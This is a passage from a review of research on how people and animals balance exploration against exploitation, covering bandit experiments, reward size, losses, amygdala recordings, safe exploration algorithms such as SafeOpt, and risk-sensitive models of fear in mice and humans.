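A study of 56 French speakers who played a long two-armed bandit on two separate days found a similar pattern. The machines' averages jumped without warning between 30, 50 and 70 points. Players had to follow instructions on a third of the turns, for the same reason as in the Horizon Task. On average they avoided uncertainty very slightly, but individuals ranged from seeking it to avoiding it. Their preferences on the two days correlated at 0.49, so a good part of this variation reflected lasting differences between them.

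These preferences were real but weak. Adding relative uncertainty to the model raised the average probability it gave to the players' actual choices by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points for expected reward and 5.7 for a habit of repeating the last choice. Leaving that habit out of the model also distorted the estimated response to uncertainty. In a bandit that keeps changing, a player knows most about the machine she has just used, so repeating a choice out of habit looks like avoiding uncertainty. Witte and colleagues' model of the restless bandit has no term for repetition, so some of the avoidance they found may be habit.

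### Anxiety, age and other differences

Studies conflict on whether anxious people avoid what they are uncertain about. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* covers six studies of anxiety, three of which found more exploration in anxious people and three less. The review attributes the conflict to the tasks, with ordinary bandits on one side and the Horizon Task, foraging and changeable bandits on the other. But it classifies Fan and colleagues' experiment as a Horizon Task when it was a two-armed bandit, so the results don't divide by task as neatly as the review suggests.

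Fan and colleagues found less directed exploration in people with more bodily symptoms of anxiety, such as a racing heart. Smith and colleagues also report less directed exploration in people who felt anxious at the time, but for a different reason. Those people chose the less-known machine slightly more often in short games, where the information was useless (r = 0.14), while in long games anxiety was almost unrelated to that choice (r = −0.04). "Less directed exploration" can therefore mean either a weaker response to uncertainty or a stronger response when the information is useless.

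Temporary and lasting anxiety may also have opposite effects on exploration. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* reports that directed exploration is higher in people with these disorders but falls when experimenters induce an unpleasant bodily state. Cost could matter too. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, anxious people were more interested in information they couldn't use, but those with bodily symptoms wanted it less when it was free. The same paper raises the possibility that anxious people dislike variable outcomes, which in some bandit tasks would look like a lack of interest in learning.

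Witte and colleagues found no significant link between their combined exploration scores and anxiety or depression. They suggest that working memory could explain the links others have reported, since it was lower in people with more symptoms (r = −0.24). Their figures imply a small effect at most, because if memory were the only connection, the correlation between symptoms and directed exploration would be about −0.24 × 0.16, or −0.04.

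Unreliable scores alone could produce much of the conflict. Suppose the true correlation between anxiety and directed exploration is −0.2, and the reliability is 0.30 for the exploration score and 0.80 for the questionnaire. The expected correlation in the data is then about −0.1, and about one in six studies of 100 people would find a positive correlation. The evidence so far doesn't show whether anxious people explore more or less.

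Smith and colleagues found that people who did well on questions with a tempting wrong answer had a somewhat larger information bonus in long games (r = 0.17), after controlling for IQ. *Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity* reports that sensation seekers avoided uncertain stimulation less than other people did, while impulsive people avoided it more, even though the two traits sound alike. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less random exploration in older adults and links it to how much evidence they require before choosing.

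### Ordering dinner

Eric Schulz and colleagues looked for directed exploration outside the laboratory in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (2019), using orders from the food-delivery service Deliveroo. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which uses the same records, reports about 1.6 million orders by 195,333 people in 197 cities over two months. Schulz and colleagues concluded that customers direct their exploration towards restaurants they are uncertain about, and that they judge unfamiliar restaurants partly by their similarity to ones they know.

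These customers spent their own money on meals they would eat, and they could reorder anything they liked, so information had a real use. The result is therefore a valuable check on games played for very small payments. But nobody controlled what each customer knew. Someone who orders from an unfamiliar restaurant may want to find out whether it is good, or may be bored with their usual food, have a voucher or have heard about the place from a friend. With about eight orders per person, the records also can't show which customers consistently seek what they are uncertain about. Customers who are about to move away would be the nearest equivalent to the Horizon Task's short games. If people try new restaurants for the information, they should largely stop in their last week in town.

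## What changes when rewards are larger or outcomes are losses?

People may explore differently when they can win or lose more money. To test this, experimenters have changed the payouts in bandit tasks by multiplying them all by the same number, adding the same number to each, or turning them into losses. Each change affects the usual choice rules differently, so a player's choices can change even if her way of exploring doesn't.

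### The same rule with bigger prizes

Suppose one machine wins 60% of the time and another wins 40%. If a win earns 20 points, the better machine is worth 4 points more per play. If a win earns 100 points, it is worth 20 points more. A softmax player with a temperature of 10 chooses the worse machine with probability 1/(1 + exp(4/10)), or 40%, when the prize is small, and 1/(1 + exp(20/10)), or 12%, when it is large. Her choices look much less random, although her temperature has not changed.

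Multiplying all rewards by a number changes softmax choices exactly as dividing the temperature by that number would. Adding 80 points to every outcome doesn't change them, because with two options softmax depends only on the difference between their values, as *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* points out.

Larger prizes can also make directed exploration seem to shrink. A player who gives the less-known machine a fixed bonus of 10 points will choose it when it is 4 points behind, but not when prizes are five times larger and the gap is 20 points. If she sets the bonus in proportion to the standard error, as the upper confidence bound does, it grows with the prize and her choices stay the same. Thompson sampling doesn't change either, because it depends only on the ratio of the gap in value to the total uncertainty, and both become five times larger.

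When choices become less noisy at higher rewards, people may be exploring less or may have become more sensitive to differences in value. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes both readings of the softmax temperature, and changing the size of the reward can't by itself show which has changed.

### Prizes of 20 or 100 points

In *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration*, Shimomura and Morita (2024) made the prize five times larger without changing the chances of winning. They preregistered the predictions that people would explore less at random and seek out uncertain options more when prizes were larger.

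The 198 people in the analysis played 30 blocks of 20 choices online. On each turn they chose between two of five pictures, whose chances of winning ranged from 20% to 80%. A win earned a coin for a bonus slot machine, which gave about 100 points in half the blocks and about 20 in the other half. Players knew which kind of block they were in. Shimomura and Morita varied the prize rather than the chance of winning because people who rarely win may come to feel that their choices make no difference, which could itself stop them exploring.

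Each block mixed new pictures with ones from earlier blocks and gave every picture a new probability of winning. A familiar picture's payoff could therefore be as uncertain as a new one's, which made it possible to separate uncertainty from novelty.

With larger prizes, people chose the picture that seemed better slightly more often (a median of 181 times in about 300 choices, compared with 176 for small prizes; p = 0.006), but they didn't win more coins. The fitted model's inverse temperature, 1/τ, which falls as choices get noisier, was about 5.7 with large prizes and 5.0 with small ones. If two pictures differ only in their chance of winning, by 0.2, these values imply that people would choose the worse one 24% of the time with large prizes and 27% with small ones.

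This change is far smaller than the drop from 40% to 12% in the invented example. The model used chances of winning, not points, so if a player's temperature in points had stayed fixed, their inverse temperature in the model would have risen fivefold. It actually rose by about one eighth. People seem to have judged the pictures almost entirely relative to the prizes on offer.

The small remaining effect could still come from scaling. Shimomura and Morita suggest a similar explanation, in which larger rewards cause larger bursts of dopamine that make choices less noisy. But players also forgot earlier results a little more slowly when the prizes were large, so they may have paid more attention. The effect doesn't look like the kind of random exploration measured by the Horizon Task, because the extra influence of winning chances in the high-prize blocks was about the same early and late in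 a block (p = 0.71).

Contrary to the prediction, people on average avoided uncertain options about as much for large prizes as for small ones (p = 0.32). But the task was a weak test of whether larger prizes increase directed exploration, because seeking more information would not have helped people. In Shimomura and Morita's simulations, players did best with an early uncertainty bonus close to zero, which is roughly what people already had.

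A Horizon Task with two sizes of prize would be a better test. If large prizes only magnify differences in value, they should reduce decision noise by the same proportion in short and long games. The usual score, noise in long games minus noise in short games, would then be misleading because it would fall even though the player responds to the horizon just as before. For example, if noise fell by a fifth, from 5 to 4 points in short games and from 8 to 6.4 in long games, the score would fall from 3 to 2.4.

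### Twenty points more on every deck

*Learning the value of information and reward over time* (Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues, 2017) reports an apparently opposite result for random exploration, which increased in the richer games. Directed exploration decreased in those games.

Their 21 participants played 128 games of a modified Horizon Task with three decks of cards. The decks averaged around 30 points in poor games and around 50 in rich ones, and individual draws always had a standard deviation of 8. Players first drew six cards as instructed. In equal games they drew two from each deck, and in unequal games they drew four from one, two from another and none from the third. They then had between one and six free choices, without knowing how many. The table shows their first free choices, and its unequal games include only those in which all three decks had the same underlying average.

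| First free choice | Poor games | Rich games |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal: the deck they had never seen | 80% | 56% |
| Unequal: the better-looking of the two seen decks | 13% | 33% |
| Unequal: the worse-looking of the two seen decks | 6% | 11% |
| Equal: any deck except the best-looking one | 19% | 33% |

Nobody told the players that some games were richer than others. Over many games they could learn that a deck was worth about 40 points on average, a sensible guess for a deck they had never seen. That guess makes the unseen deck seem about 10 points better than the others in a poor game and about 10 points worse in a rich one. Even a player with no interest in information would therefore choose it less often in rich games. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues found that a learning model that places no value on information predicts this drop.

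That model wrongly predicts that players in rich games will mostly take the best-looking deck. They still chose the unseen deck more often (p = 0.01). The choices fit much better with a model in which each card a player sees from a deck makes that deck less attractive. The experiment is good evidence that people were drawn to the unseen deck, but not that a richer setting weakened the attraction. Part of the attraction may have been a taste for novelty, since players chose the deck they had seen twice about as often as the one they had seen four times.

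The rise in random exploration is doubtful too. In unequal games, players chose the worse-looking seen deck more often when the game was rich, but they also chose the better-looking one more often, because they chose the unseen deck less. When they picked one of the two seen decks, they took the worse-looking one about 32% of the time in poor games and 25% in rich ones.

The problem in the equal games is that, when the decks' averages were unequal, rich games had two good decks and one bad one, while poor games had one good deck and two bad ones. Suppose the decks have paid 56, 54 and 36 points in a rich game, and 44, 26 and 24 in a poor one. A softmax player with a temperature of 5 passes over the deck that has paid the most 41% of the time in the rich game and 4% in the poor one, though her choices are equally noisy in both. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues suggest that switching decks was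 less worthwhile or had a greater downside in poor games. But both of their models predicted the rise in random exploration in rich games without assuming any change in the value of switching.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. One multiplied a prize that players knew about, and the other changed the averages without telling players. Neither gives good evidence that people adopt a different way of exploring when rewards are larger.

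### When every outcome is a loss

*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) compares how people explore for gains and for losses, using two versions of the Horizon Task. In one version, the machines added points, and one machine of each pair averaged 40 or 60. In the other, the machines took points away, and one of each pair averaged −40 or −60. The analysis covers 34 people, who each played 160 games of both versions.

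People used both directed and random exploration whether they were winning or losing points. They chose the less-known machine more often when they had more choices left, and this increase was about the same for gains and losses (p = 0.54 for a difference). They also chose the worse-looking machine more often in long games, and losses had no clear effect on how often they did so (p = 0.30).

Losses did make people favour the less-known machine more, but this happened even in short games, so it is a baseline preference rather than directed exploration. The probability that the fitted bonus was larger for losses was 99.8% in short games and 88% in long ones.

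Krueger and colleagues' results go against an obvious explanation, Prospect Theory, which is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each further point matters less the further a person already is from zero, so people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, and a gamble to a sure loss. The effect should be strongest near zero, so players should lean towards the less-known machine more at −40 than at −60. Instead, they leaned towards it more at −60 (p = 0.02). With gains, players chose the less-known machine less often at 60 than at 40, which also goes against the theory, though that difference was not significant on its own (p = 0.07).

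Krueger and colleagues attribute the pattern to players' starting expectations, whose effect can look like an information bonus. Suppose a player expects −30 points from every machine and gives that expectation as much weight as one result. If two machines both average −60, the one she has played once looks 7.5 points better than the one she has played three times. If both average −40, it looks only 2.5 points better. With gains and a starting expectation of 30, the machine played once looks 7.5 points worse if both average 60 and 2.5 points worse if both average 40.

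On this account, players are too optimistic about losses and too pessimistic about gains. Both errors can come from the same starting expectation of zero points in every game.

*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* gives further evidence that Prospect Theory works less well when people learn about outcomes by trying them. People who learned from experience gambled more for gains than for losses, again the reverse of what the theory predicts. This doesn't contradict the pull toward less familiar machines that Krueger and colleagues found, because gambling in this study meant accepting a more variable outcome.

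### Restless under losses

In other experiments, people switched between options more when they were losing. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) analysed the choices of 198 people, who each made 100 choices in each of several problems. One option always had the same outcome, and the other had either a better or a worse one. The outcomes were all gains in some problems and all losses in others.

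Of these people, 63% switched more often under losses and 35% switched more often under gains. The average difference was small and mostly came early, and at the 62nd choice it was reversed. Loss problems also have lower average payouts by definition, and this could matter more than the sign of the outcomes (whether they are gains or losses). Sign predicted switching somewhat better than average payout did, but the data don't clearly separate the two (p = 0.08).

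People may switch options to gather information, at random, or in reaction to a bad result. Krueger and colleagues report that staying after a win and shifting after a loss was the rule that best described exploration in this analysis. Someone following that rule will switch often when every outcome is a loss, without estimating how much she knows about either option.

Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen (2024), in *Framing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off*, used a bandit with ten boxes. Each of the 62 people in the analysis played six blocks of 70 choices. The boxes averaged around 50 points in two blocks, around −50 in two and around zero in two.

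The researchers first simulated players with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. These players switched less often when outcomes were losses. This is another case of reward scaling, since counting every lost point double also doubles the differences between the boxes, which makes choices less noisy.

Real players did the opposite, switching more under losses than under gains, and the fitted model showed noisier choices (p = 0.002). Players who were more loss-averse in a separate coin-toss game increased their switching more (r = 0.31). Relative to what each kind of block offered, players scored best when gains and losses were mixed and worst when all outcomes were gains.

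Players also misjudged the boxes they hadn't opened, undervaluing them in gain blocks and overvaluing them in loss blocks. Danwitz and colleagues reproduced the main pattern by simulating players whose expectations were 15 points too close to zero. If boxes average 50 points and a player expects 35 from an unopened one, a mediocre box that gives 45 looks good enough to stay with. If they average −50 and she expects −35, even a good box at −42 looks worse than an unopened one, so she tries another. As in the Horizon Task, expectations that lag behind the true averages make people stay with familiar options when outcomes are good and try others when outcomes are bad.

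Danwitz and colleagues say, however, that wrong expectations don't fully account for the noisier choices or the link with loss aversion, and they suggest that stress might contribute. Krueger and colleagues found no clear increase in noise when outcomes were losses. Their players had only two machines and began each game with four instructed choices, which left less room for mistaken expectations about options they hadn't tried.

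*Exploration in Domains with Gains or Losses*, a 2025 conference abstract by Danwitz, reports two more online experiments. People again explored less for gains than for losses, but this time they performed better for gains. When a block's outcomes were better than earlier blocks had led people to expect, they explored less, mainly because they became less optimistic about uncertain options. When outcomes were worse than expected, their choices became noisier.

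The reversal in performance suggests that losses don't consistently make exploration better or worse. Extra switching helps someone who would have settled too early and hurts someone who has already found the best option. The finding about unexpectedly rich blocks fits the drop in choices of the unseen deck in Cogliati Dezza and colleagues' experiment, where players also had to compare new results with what they expected. It fits less well with the increase in random exploration reported for rich games in that experiment, which is another reason to doubt the increase.

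### Recordings from the amygdala

Tamar Reitich-Stolero, Rony Paz and colleagues looked for the source of this restlessness in single brain cells. They published the experiment in *Nature*, and the Weizmann Institute's *Avoiding Loss* (2025) describes it. The participants had severe epilepsy, and doctors had implanted electrodes deep in their brains to find where the seizures began.

A sound signalled whether participants could gain or lose points on the next trial. They then chose between two shapes, one with a high chance of a gain or loss and the other with a low chance. In gain trials they generally stuck with the better shape once they had learned which it was. In loss trials they sometimes switched away from it and kept looking for a way to avoid losses altogether.

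The researchers recorded hundreds of cells. Some in the temporal cortex and the amygdala, which helps the brain process fear and threats, fired faster just before a person explored. The increase was equal for gains and losses, so it can't explain why people explored more under losses.

Noise in the activity of amygdala cells may better explain how losses affect exploration. The cells' firing rates fluctuated more when people faced losses and when they explored. According to the Weizmann Institute, a computational model linked this noise to feelings of uncertainty, and people responded more strongly to uncertainty when they could lose.

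Being unsure which shape is better might cause both noisier amygdala activity and more switching, so the noise may not itself make choices more random. The type of exploration is also unclear, because a person might leave the better shape to learn, at random or in reaction to the last loss. If the noise does make choices more variable, that would match Danwitz and colleagues' finding of noisier choices more closely than the Horizon Task results, in which losses shifted people towards the less-known machine without clearly adding noise.

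### What the players stood to lose

The points in these experiments were worth very little. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues paid one euro cent for every 60 points, so the 20 points that separated a rich deck from a poor one were worth a third of a cent. In Danwitz and colleagues' experiment, choosing a box that was 10 points worse cost players at most 0.8 pence. Shimomura and Morita told their players that the bonus depended on performance but gave everyone the same 646 yen, about $4.40. Players didn't know this while choosing, so it shouldn't have affected their choices, but even the bonus they hoped for was probably modest.

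The losses were also mostly nominal, because players who lost points earned a smaller bonus but still made money overall. Krueger and colleagues paid $12 for taking part plus a bonus of up to $3, and Danwitz and colleagues paid £2.75 plus an average bonus of £3.23.

There is little evidence on whether larger payments would change how people explore. *What to Choose Next* compared people on fixed pay with people whose pay depended on their performance and found no difference in exploration (p = 0.95). But with 15 people in each group, the comparison would probably have missed any effect smaller than about one standard deviation.

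We also can't extrapolate from points to much higher stakes. Shimomura and Morita's players adjusted almost completely to a fivefold change in the prize, but that doesn't mean people would adjust as easily if the stakes rose from a few dollars to a month's wages. A bad result in these games also never stopped anyone from choosing again, whereas an injury or a predator can.

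## How do people and animals explore when a mistake can do lasting harm?

A player whose mistake ends the game also loses all her later turns. Suppose a familiar option gives 50 points a turn for 100 turns, or 5,000 points in all. A new option gives 60, but each time she chooses it there is a 2% chance that she gets nothing and the game ends. The new option averages 58.8 points on any single turn, which is more than the familiar one gives. But a player who always chose it would average only about 2,550 points over the whole game, because half of such players would be out by turn 35.

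In principle, a single reward scale can handle this if the player lowers the new option's value to account for every future turn she might lose by choosing it. But she has to know the 2% risk first, and she can't learn it from her own accidents if the first one ends the game. Even if she survives, later gains can cancel out an early injury in a single running score. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, argue that most solutions to the explore-exploit problem have this weakness because they measure rewards and punishments on the same scale.

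Engineers often keep the two apart by writing a constrained decision problem:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

Here r is the reward on each turn, c is the harm, γ gives later turns less weight, and b is the most harm the engineer will accept, however large the reward. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that people may trade some harms against reward but treat others, such as severe tissue damage, as limits. The formula limits only the average harm, though, so a robot could satisfy it and still have some runs with severe harm.

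### Staying above a line

SafeOpt is an algorithm that applies a stricter limit to every choice. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for problems such as finding the best electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries without ever using a painful setting. The user sets a threshold h, and the algorithm looks for the best option while avoiding any whose average might fall below h. In its simplest form, each round goes like this:

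1. Estimate the average reward μ of every option and the standard error σ of that estimate. The method, called Gaussian process regression, assumes that similar options give similar results, so it can also make estimates for untried options.
2. Calculate a lower bound, μ − kσ, and an upper bound, μ + kσ, where k sets how cautious the algorithm is.
3. Keep only the options whose lower bound is at least h. These form the safe set.
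4. Within the safe set, find the maximizers, which could still turn out to be the best option. Their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound.
5. Also within the safe set, find the expanders. A good result from one of these would show that some option outside the set is safe too.
6. Try whichever maximizer or expander has the widest gap between its bounds, then start again with the new result.

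The last step is directed exploration, but the algorithm seeks out uncertainty only among options that have already passed the safety test.

The original version also relies on a limit to how much the reward can change between neighbouring options. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants leave this limit out of the safety test, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the simpler test in step 3. But the limit makes it easy to see how the safe set grows. Suppose a device has 20 settings, the threshold is 50, and neighbouring settings differ by at most 5 points. If setting 3 averages at least 62, settings 1 to 5 must each average at least 52. Setting 6 could average as little as 47, so the algorithm doesn't try it. If the algorithm then tries setting 5 and finds that it averages at least 57, setting 6 becomes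 safe as well.

The algorithm can't cross a dip below the threshold. If setting 9 averages 49, it will never reach setting 18, even if 18 averages 90. Any safe method with the same information would have this problem, so Sui and colleagues aim only to find a setting close to the best one the algorithm can safely reach. They prove that it does so, and stays above the threshold throughout, with a probability the user chooses in advance. The proof requires at least one setting known to be safe at the start and correct assumptions about how smooth the rewards are. It also covers only each setting's average, so a single noisy result can still fall below the threshold. Making the bounds more cautious than necessary slows the search considerably.

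### Do people search this way?

Eric Schulz and colleagues used SafeOpt to study how people search when a bad result ends the round. They first reported their two online experiments in *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016), then reanalyzed them in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

In the first experiment, 61 people looked for high rewards among 21 positions along a line, where neighbouring positions gave similar rewards. Each of the nine rounds began by revealing one safe position and allowed up to ten choices. Any result below a threshold, marked in red, ended the round, and the player lost the chance to earn more. According to the 2018 paper, between 55% and 80% of positions gave rewards below the threshold, depending on the group.

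In the second experiment, 62 people searched a square grid of tiles worth up to 100 points. Five of their ten rounds were risky, meaning that a result below 50 ended the round. In the other five, low results did not end the round.

Schulz and colleagues first used logistic regression to test whether people favoured options that SafeOpt would classify as safe, as maximizers or as expanders. The table shows the coefficients. A coefficient of 0.85 means the odds of choosing an option were about 2.3 times higher if it belonged to the corresponding set.

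| Set | Experiment 1, 2016 paper | Experiment 1, 2018 paper | Experiment 2 (risky rounds), 2016 paper | Experiment 2 (risky rounds), 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.57 | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| Maximizer | 1.72 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 1.16 |
| Expander | 0.12 | −0.44 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Both papers report that people preferred safe options and did little to enlarge the safe set. They disagree on how much people cared about finding the maximum in the second experiment, although both describe the same participants. They also disagree on whether people in risky rounds lasted longer than someone choosing at random would have. The finer details therefore depend heavily on the analysis.

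The idea that people check safety first and reward second comes from the 2016 paper, in which Schulz and colleagues fitted decision trees, which split choices by one criterion at a time. In the first experiment, the best tree split options by their probability of being safe and then by their probability of beating the best result so far. In the second, only safety mattered. They suggest that people simplified the second task because its grid was harder to search than the line in the first.

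For the 2018 paper, Schulz and colleagues compared four rules by how well each predicted rounds held back from the fitting. Two were the upper confidence bound and the probability of improving on the best result so far. A third was a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus. The fourth chose according to

P(safe) = Φ( (μ − h) / σ )

With a threshold of 50, an option with an estimated average of 60 and a standard error of 5 has a 97.7% chance of being safe, while one with an estimated average of 80 and a standard error of 20 has a 93.3% chance. Someone following the safety rule would choose the first option, but someone using an upper confidence bound with a bonus of one standard error would choose the second. The safety rule predicted choices best in the first experiment and in the risky rounds of the second. In the rounds without a threshold,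 no rule was clearly better than the others when combined with Gaussian process learning.

This is good evidence that the threshold changed how people chose, because the same people played both kinds of round. It is weaker evidence that they put safety before reward, because in these tasks an option is unsafe when its reward is low. A well-known option with a high average is therefore both the safest and the most profitable. Greedy choice alone doesn't explain the result, since an upper confidence bound model with almost no bonus is nearly greedy and still predicted choices in the risky rounds less well. Separating the two motives would take a task in which reward and harm are different things, such as money and electric shocks. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that tracks reward and safety separately.

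People also had little reason to enlarge the safe set, because they had at most ten choices in which to use what they found. They did not stay closer to their previous choice in risky rounds than in harmless ones (p > 0.7), so caution does not explain all of their local searching. The harm was also small, since the maximum bonus was $1 over nine rounds. Losing a whole round in the first experiment cost about 11 cents, and the loss did not carry over to the next round.

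### Fear that fades as surprises do

Animals can pull back from something that has hurt them without calculating which options are safe. Psychologists call such automatic reactions Pavlovian and contrast them with instrumental learning, in which the animal learns what each action leads to. Mahajan and colleagues built a model in which both influence every choice.

The instrumental part learns a value Q for each action, counting rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian part learns only from punishments. It keeps an estimate F of how much punishment to expect in each situation, whatever the animal does there. The model then scores the actions as follows:

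withdrawing: (1 − ω)·Q + ω·F

any other action: (1 − ω)·Q

A softmax turns the scores into choices. The weight ω, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much fear matters. F doesn't depend on rewards, so even a very large reward can't erase it.

In the flexible version of the model, ω is a running average of how far recent results were from the model's predictions, multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. Frequent surprises therefore make the model more cautious, and the instrumental part takes over as the surroundings become predictable. An upper confidence bound has the opposite effect, because it makes a chooser more willing to approach unfamiliar options. In the simulations, pleasant surprises raise ω as much as painful ones do.

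Suppose touching an object leads to a shock 20% of the time, withdrawing from it leads to one 80% of the time, and F is 0.4. If a shock counts as −1, the instrumental values are −0.2 for touching and −0.8 for withdrawing, so touching is better. With ω at 0.3, touching scores −0.14 and withdrawing −0.44, and the model mostly touches. With ω at 0.7, touching scores −0.06 and withdrawing +0.04, so the model leans towards withdrawing, even though it brings more shocks. The preference switches at ω = 0.6. Fear does harm in this example because withdrawing is the wrong response, but it helps when withdrawing is right.

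### What the simulations found

Mahajan and colleagues tested the model in a simulated grid. Over 1,000 attempts, a learner had to find its way to a goal worth 1, past squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. They measured safety by the total pain and efficiency by the total number of steps.

Raising a fixed ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps. With ω at 0.9, the learner did badly on both measures because it kept wandering instead of pursuing the goal. The version with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because the unreliable moves kept causing surprises.

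In a second maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward involved at least 0.5 of pain. The larger reward was still a slightly better choice. A learner without fear visited both arms about equally often. The more fear the learner had, the less it visited the painful arm and the less it learned about the reward there.

A learner that avoids more harm usually takes longer to find out where the rewards are. Mahajan and colleagues call this the safety-efficiency trade-off. Mahajan and Seymour report that theoretical work has found similar trade-offs elsewhere, such as in constrained decision problems, where tighter limits on harm slow learning about reward.

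The advantage of a flexible weight is less certain than it appears from this comparison. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best settings of the flexible version in each maze, but in the main maze they compared it with only three fixed weights. It would be fairer to choose the fixed weight by the same kind of search. They claim only that some settings of the flexible version ease the trade-off. The learner also started with withdrawal moves that the researchers had worked out by training it on the punishments in the same maze. They treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, but an animal in a new place may not know which way is out.

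Some of the extra steps may come from noise instead of fear. Multiplying every Q by 1 − ω makes choices among the other actions noisier. Setting ω to 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the softmax temperature, and setting it to 0.9 is equivalent to multiplying the temperature by ten. A very fearful learner in this model therefore also chooses much more randomly.

### Jellyfish in virtual reality

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a flexible fear response in 28 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and changed to one of four colours. The player had to touch it or pull her hand back, and then sometimes got an electric shock. The researchers set the shocks at 80% of the strongest level each person was willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

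Touching one colour led to a shock 20% of the time, and pulling back from it led to one 80% of the time. For another colour, these chances were reversed. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours gave a shock half the time whatever the player did, and then each began to follow one of the two rules.

Perfect play would have led to about 66 shocks on average and random play to about 120. Players averaged 89 shocks, so they learned a good deal. If fear depends on uncertainty, they should have wrongly pulled back more often, touched more slowly and withdrawn faster while two of the jellyfish were unpredictable.

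The direct measures of choices and response times showed no statistically significant effect of this kind. Mahajan and colleagues say the measures were noisy and couldn't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one. The support for the model comes from comparing how well four versions fitted the choices:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Basic | learning from shocks |
| With a side preference | a constant leaning towards touching or withdrawing |
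| With fixed fear | a pull towards withdrawing, with constant ω |
| With flexible fear | ω that follows recent surprises |

The last version fitted best, both for choices alone and for choices and response times together. For choices, adding the constant leaning, which for most people was towards touching, improved the fit most. Making fear flexible improved it second most.

Uncertainty only fell during this experiment, and so did the fitted weight. But the weight could also have fallen because something else wore off over the 240 trials, such as nervousness about the headset or sensitivity to the shocks. None of the four versions included a fear that faded with time, so comparing them can't rule this out. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that start out predictable and become unpredictable. Skin conductance might have given separate evidence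 of fear, but movement spoiled the recordings.

They also accept that a separate fear system may not be necessary, because an instrumental learner that gave punishments more weight could behave in much the same way. In the experiment, a model with a flexible weight on fear described people's choices better than one with a fixed weight, but this doesn't show that uncertainty makes the weight change.

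### Looking only at the worst cases

A cautious chooser might instead have a different aim. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases, α. For a total reward G with a smooth distribution,

CVaR_α(G) = E[ G | G ≤ v_α ]

where v_α is the value that G falls below in a fraction α of cases. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α approaches zero, it approaches the single worst outcome.

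Suppose an option gives 10 points 95% of the time and takes away 100 points the other 5%. It averages 4.5 points over all cases, −1 over the worst half, and −45 over the worst tenth, because half of the cases in that tenth are the large loss. Someone offered a sure 2 points instead should take the gamble if she cares about the average over all cases, but the sure 2 points if she cares only about the average over the worst 68% or fewer.

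Unlike variance, CVaR doesn't penalise an option for unusually good results. It also differs from pessimism, because someone with a low α can know the true odds and still focus mostly on the bad cases.

### Mice and a strange object

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, used CVaR to explain how 26 mice explored a new object in a familiar arena. The data came from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues. The object was harmless, and the mice were free to approach or ignore it.

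A mouse could approach cautiously, keeping its tail behind it and its nose towards the object, or confidently, with its tail exposed. All the mice began cautiously. Twelve, which Shen and Dayan call brave, switched to confident visits, made many of them and then lost interest. Five intermediate mice also switched but kept up their visits. The other nine were timid and never made a confident approach.

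In the model, a mouse imagines that a predator may notice it. The danger rises while the mouse stays at the object and resets when it returns to safety. Its curiosity falls near the object and recovers while it is away. A confident visit satisfies more of that curiosity but leaves the mouse less likely to escape. Each mouse weighs the danger against its curiosity using a CVaR with its own α, which applies afresh at each step.

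No predator ever came, so every visit was evidence of safety. The more firmly a mouse already believed in the danger, the less it learned from each visit. Suppose two mice each expect a 25% chance that a predator notices them, but one holds this belief as if it had made 4 earlier visits and the other as if it had made 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to about 7% and the second's to about 23%. The brave mice's fitted beliefs were like the first mouse's, and the timid mice's were like the second's. The two groups began with fairly similar fears about short visits (0.22 and 0.28 on average), but their initial fears about long visits differed more.

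The fitted α was generally lower in the more timid mice, which would suggest that they paid more attention to the worst cases. But Shen and Dayan couldn't separate a low α from a pessimistic starting belief. A mouse that expects little danger but cares mostly about the worst cases behaves like one that expects more danger and cares about the average. A version of the model in which every mouse cared about the average fitted equally well, provided that their starting beliefs differed. Differences in α alone could not reproduce the range of behaviour.

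Comparison with another group makes the fitted α look even less like a stable trait. Nine mice met a familiar object in a setting where they had not seen it before, and eight of them behaved like brave mice. The fitted α was higher for these eight than for the brave mice that met an unfamiliar object. If α measured a lasting attitude to risk, knowing the object should not have raised it. We therefore learn more from the experiment about what mice may believe than about whether they focus on the worst cases.

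### A constraint, a bias or a different goal?

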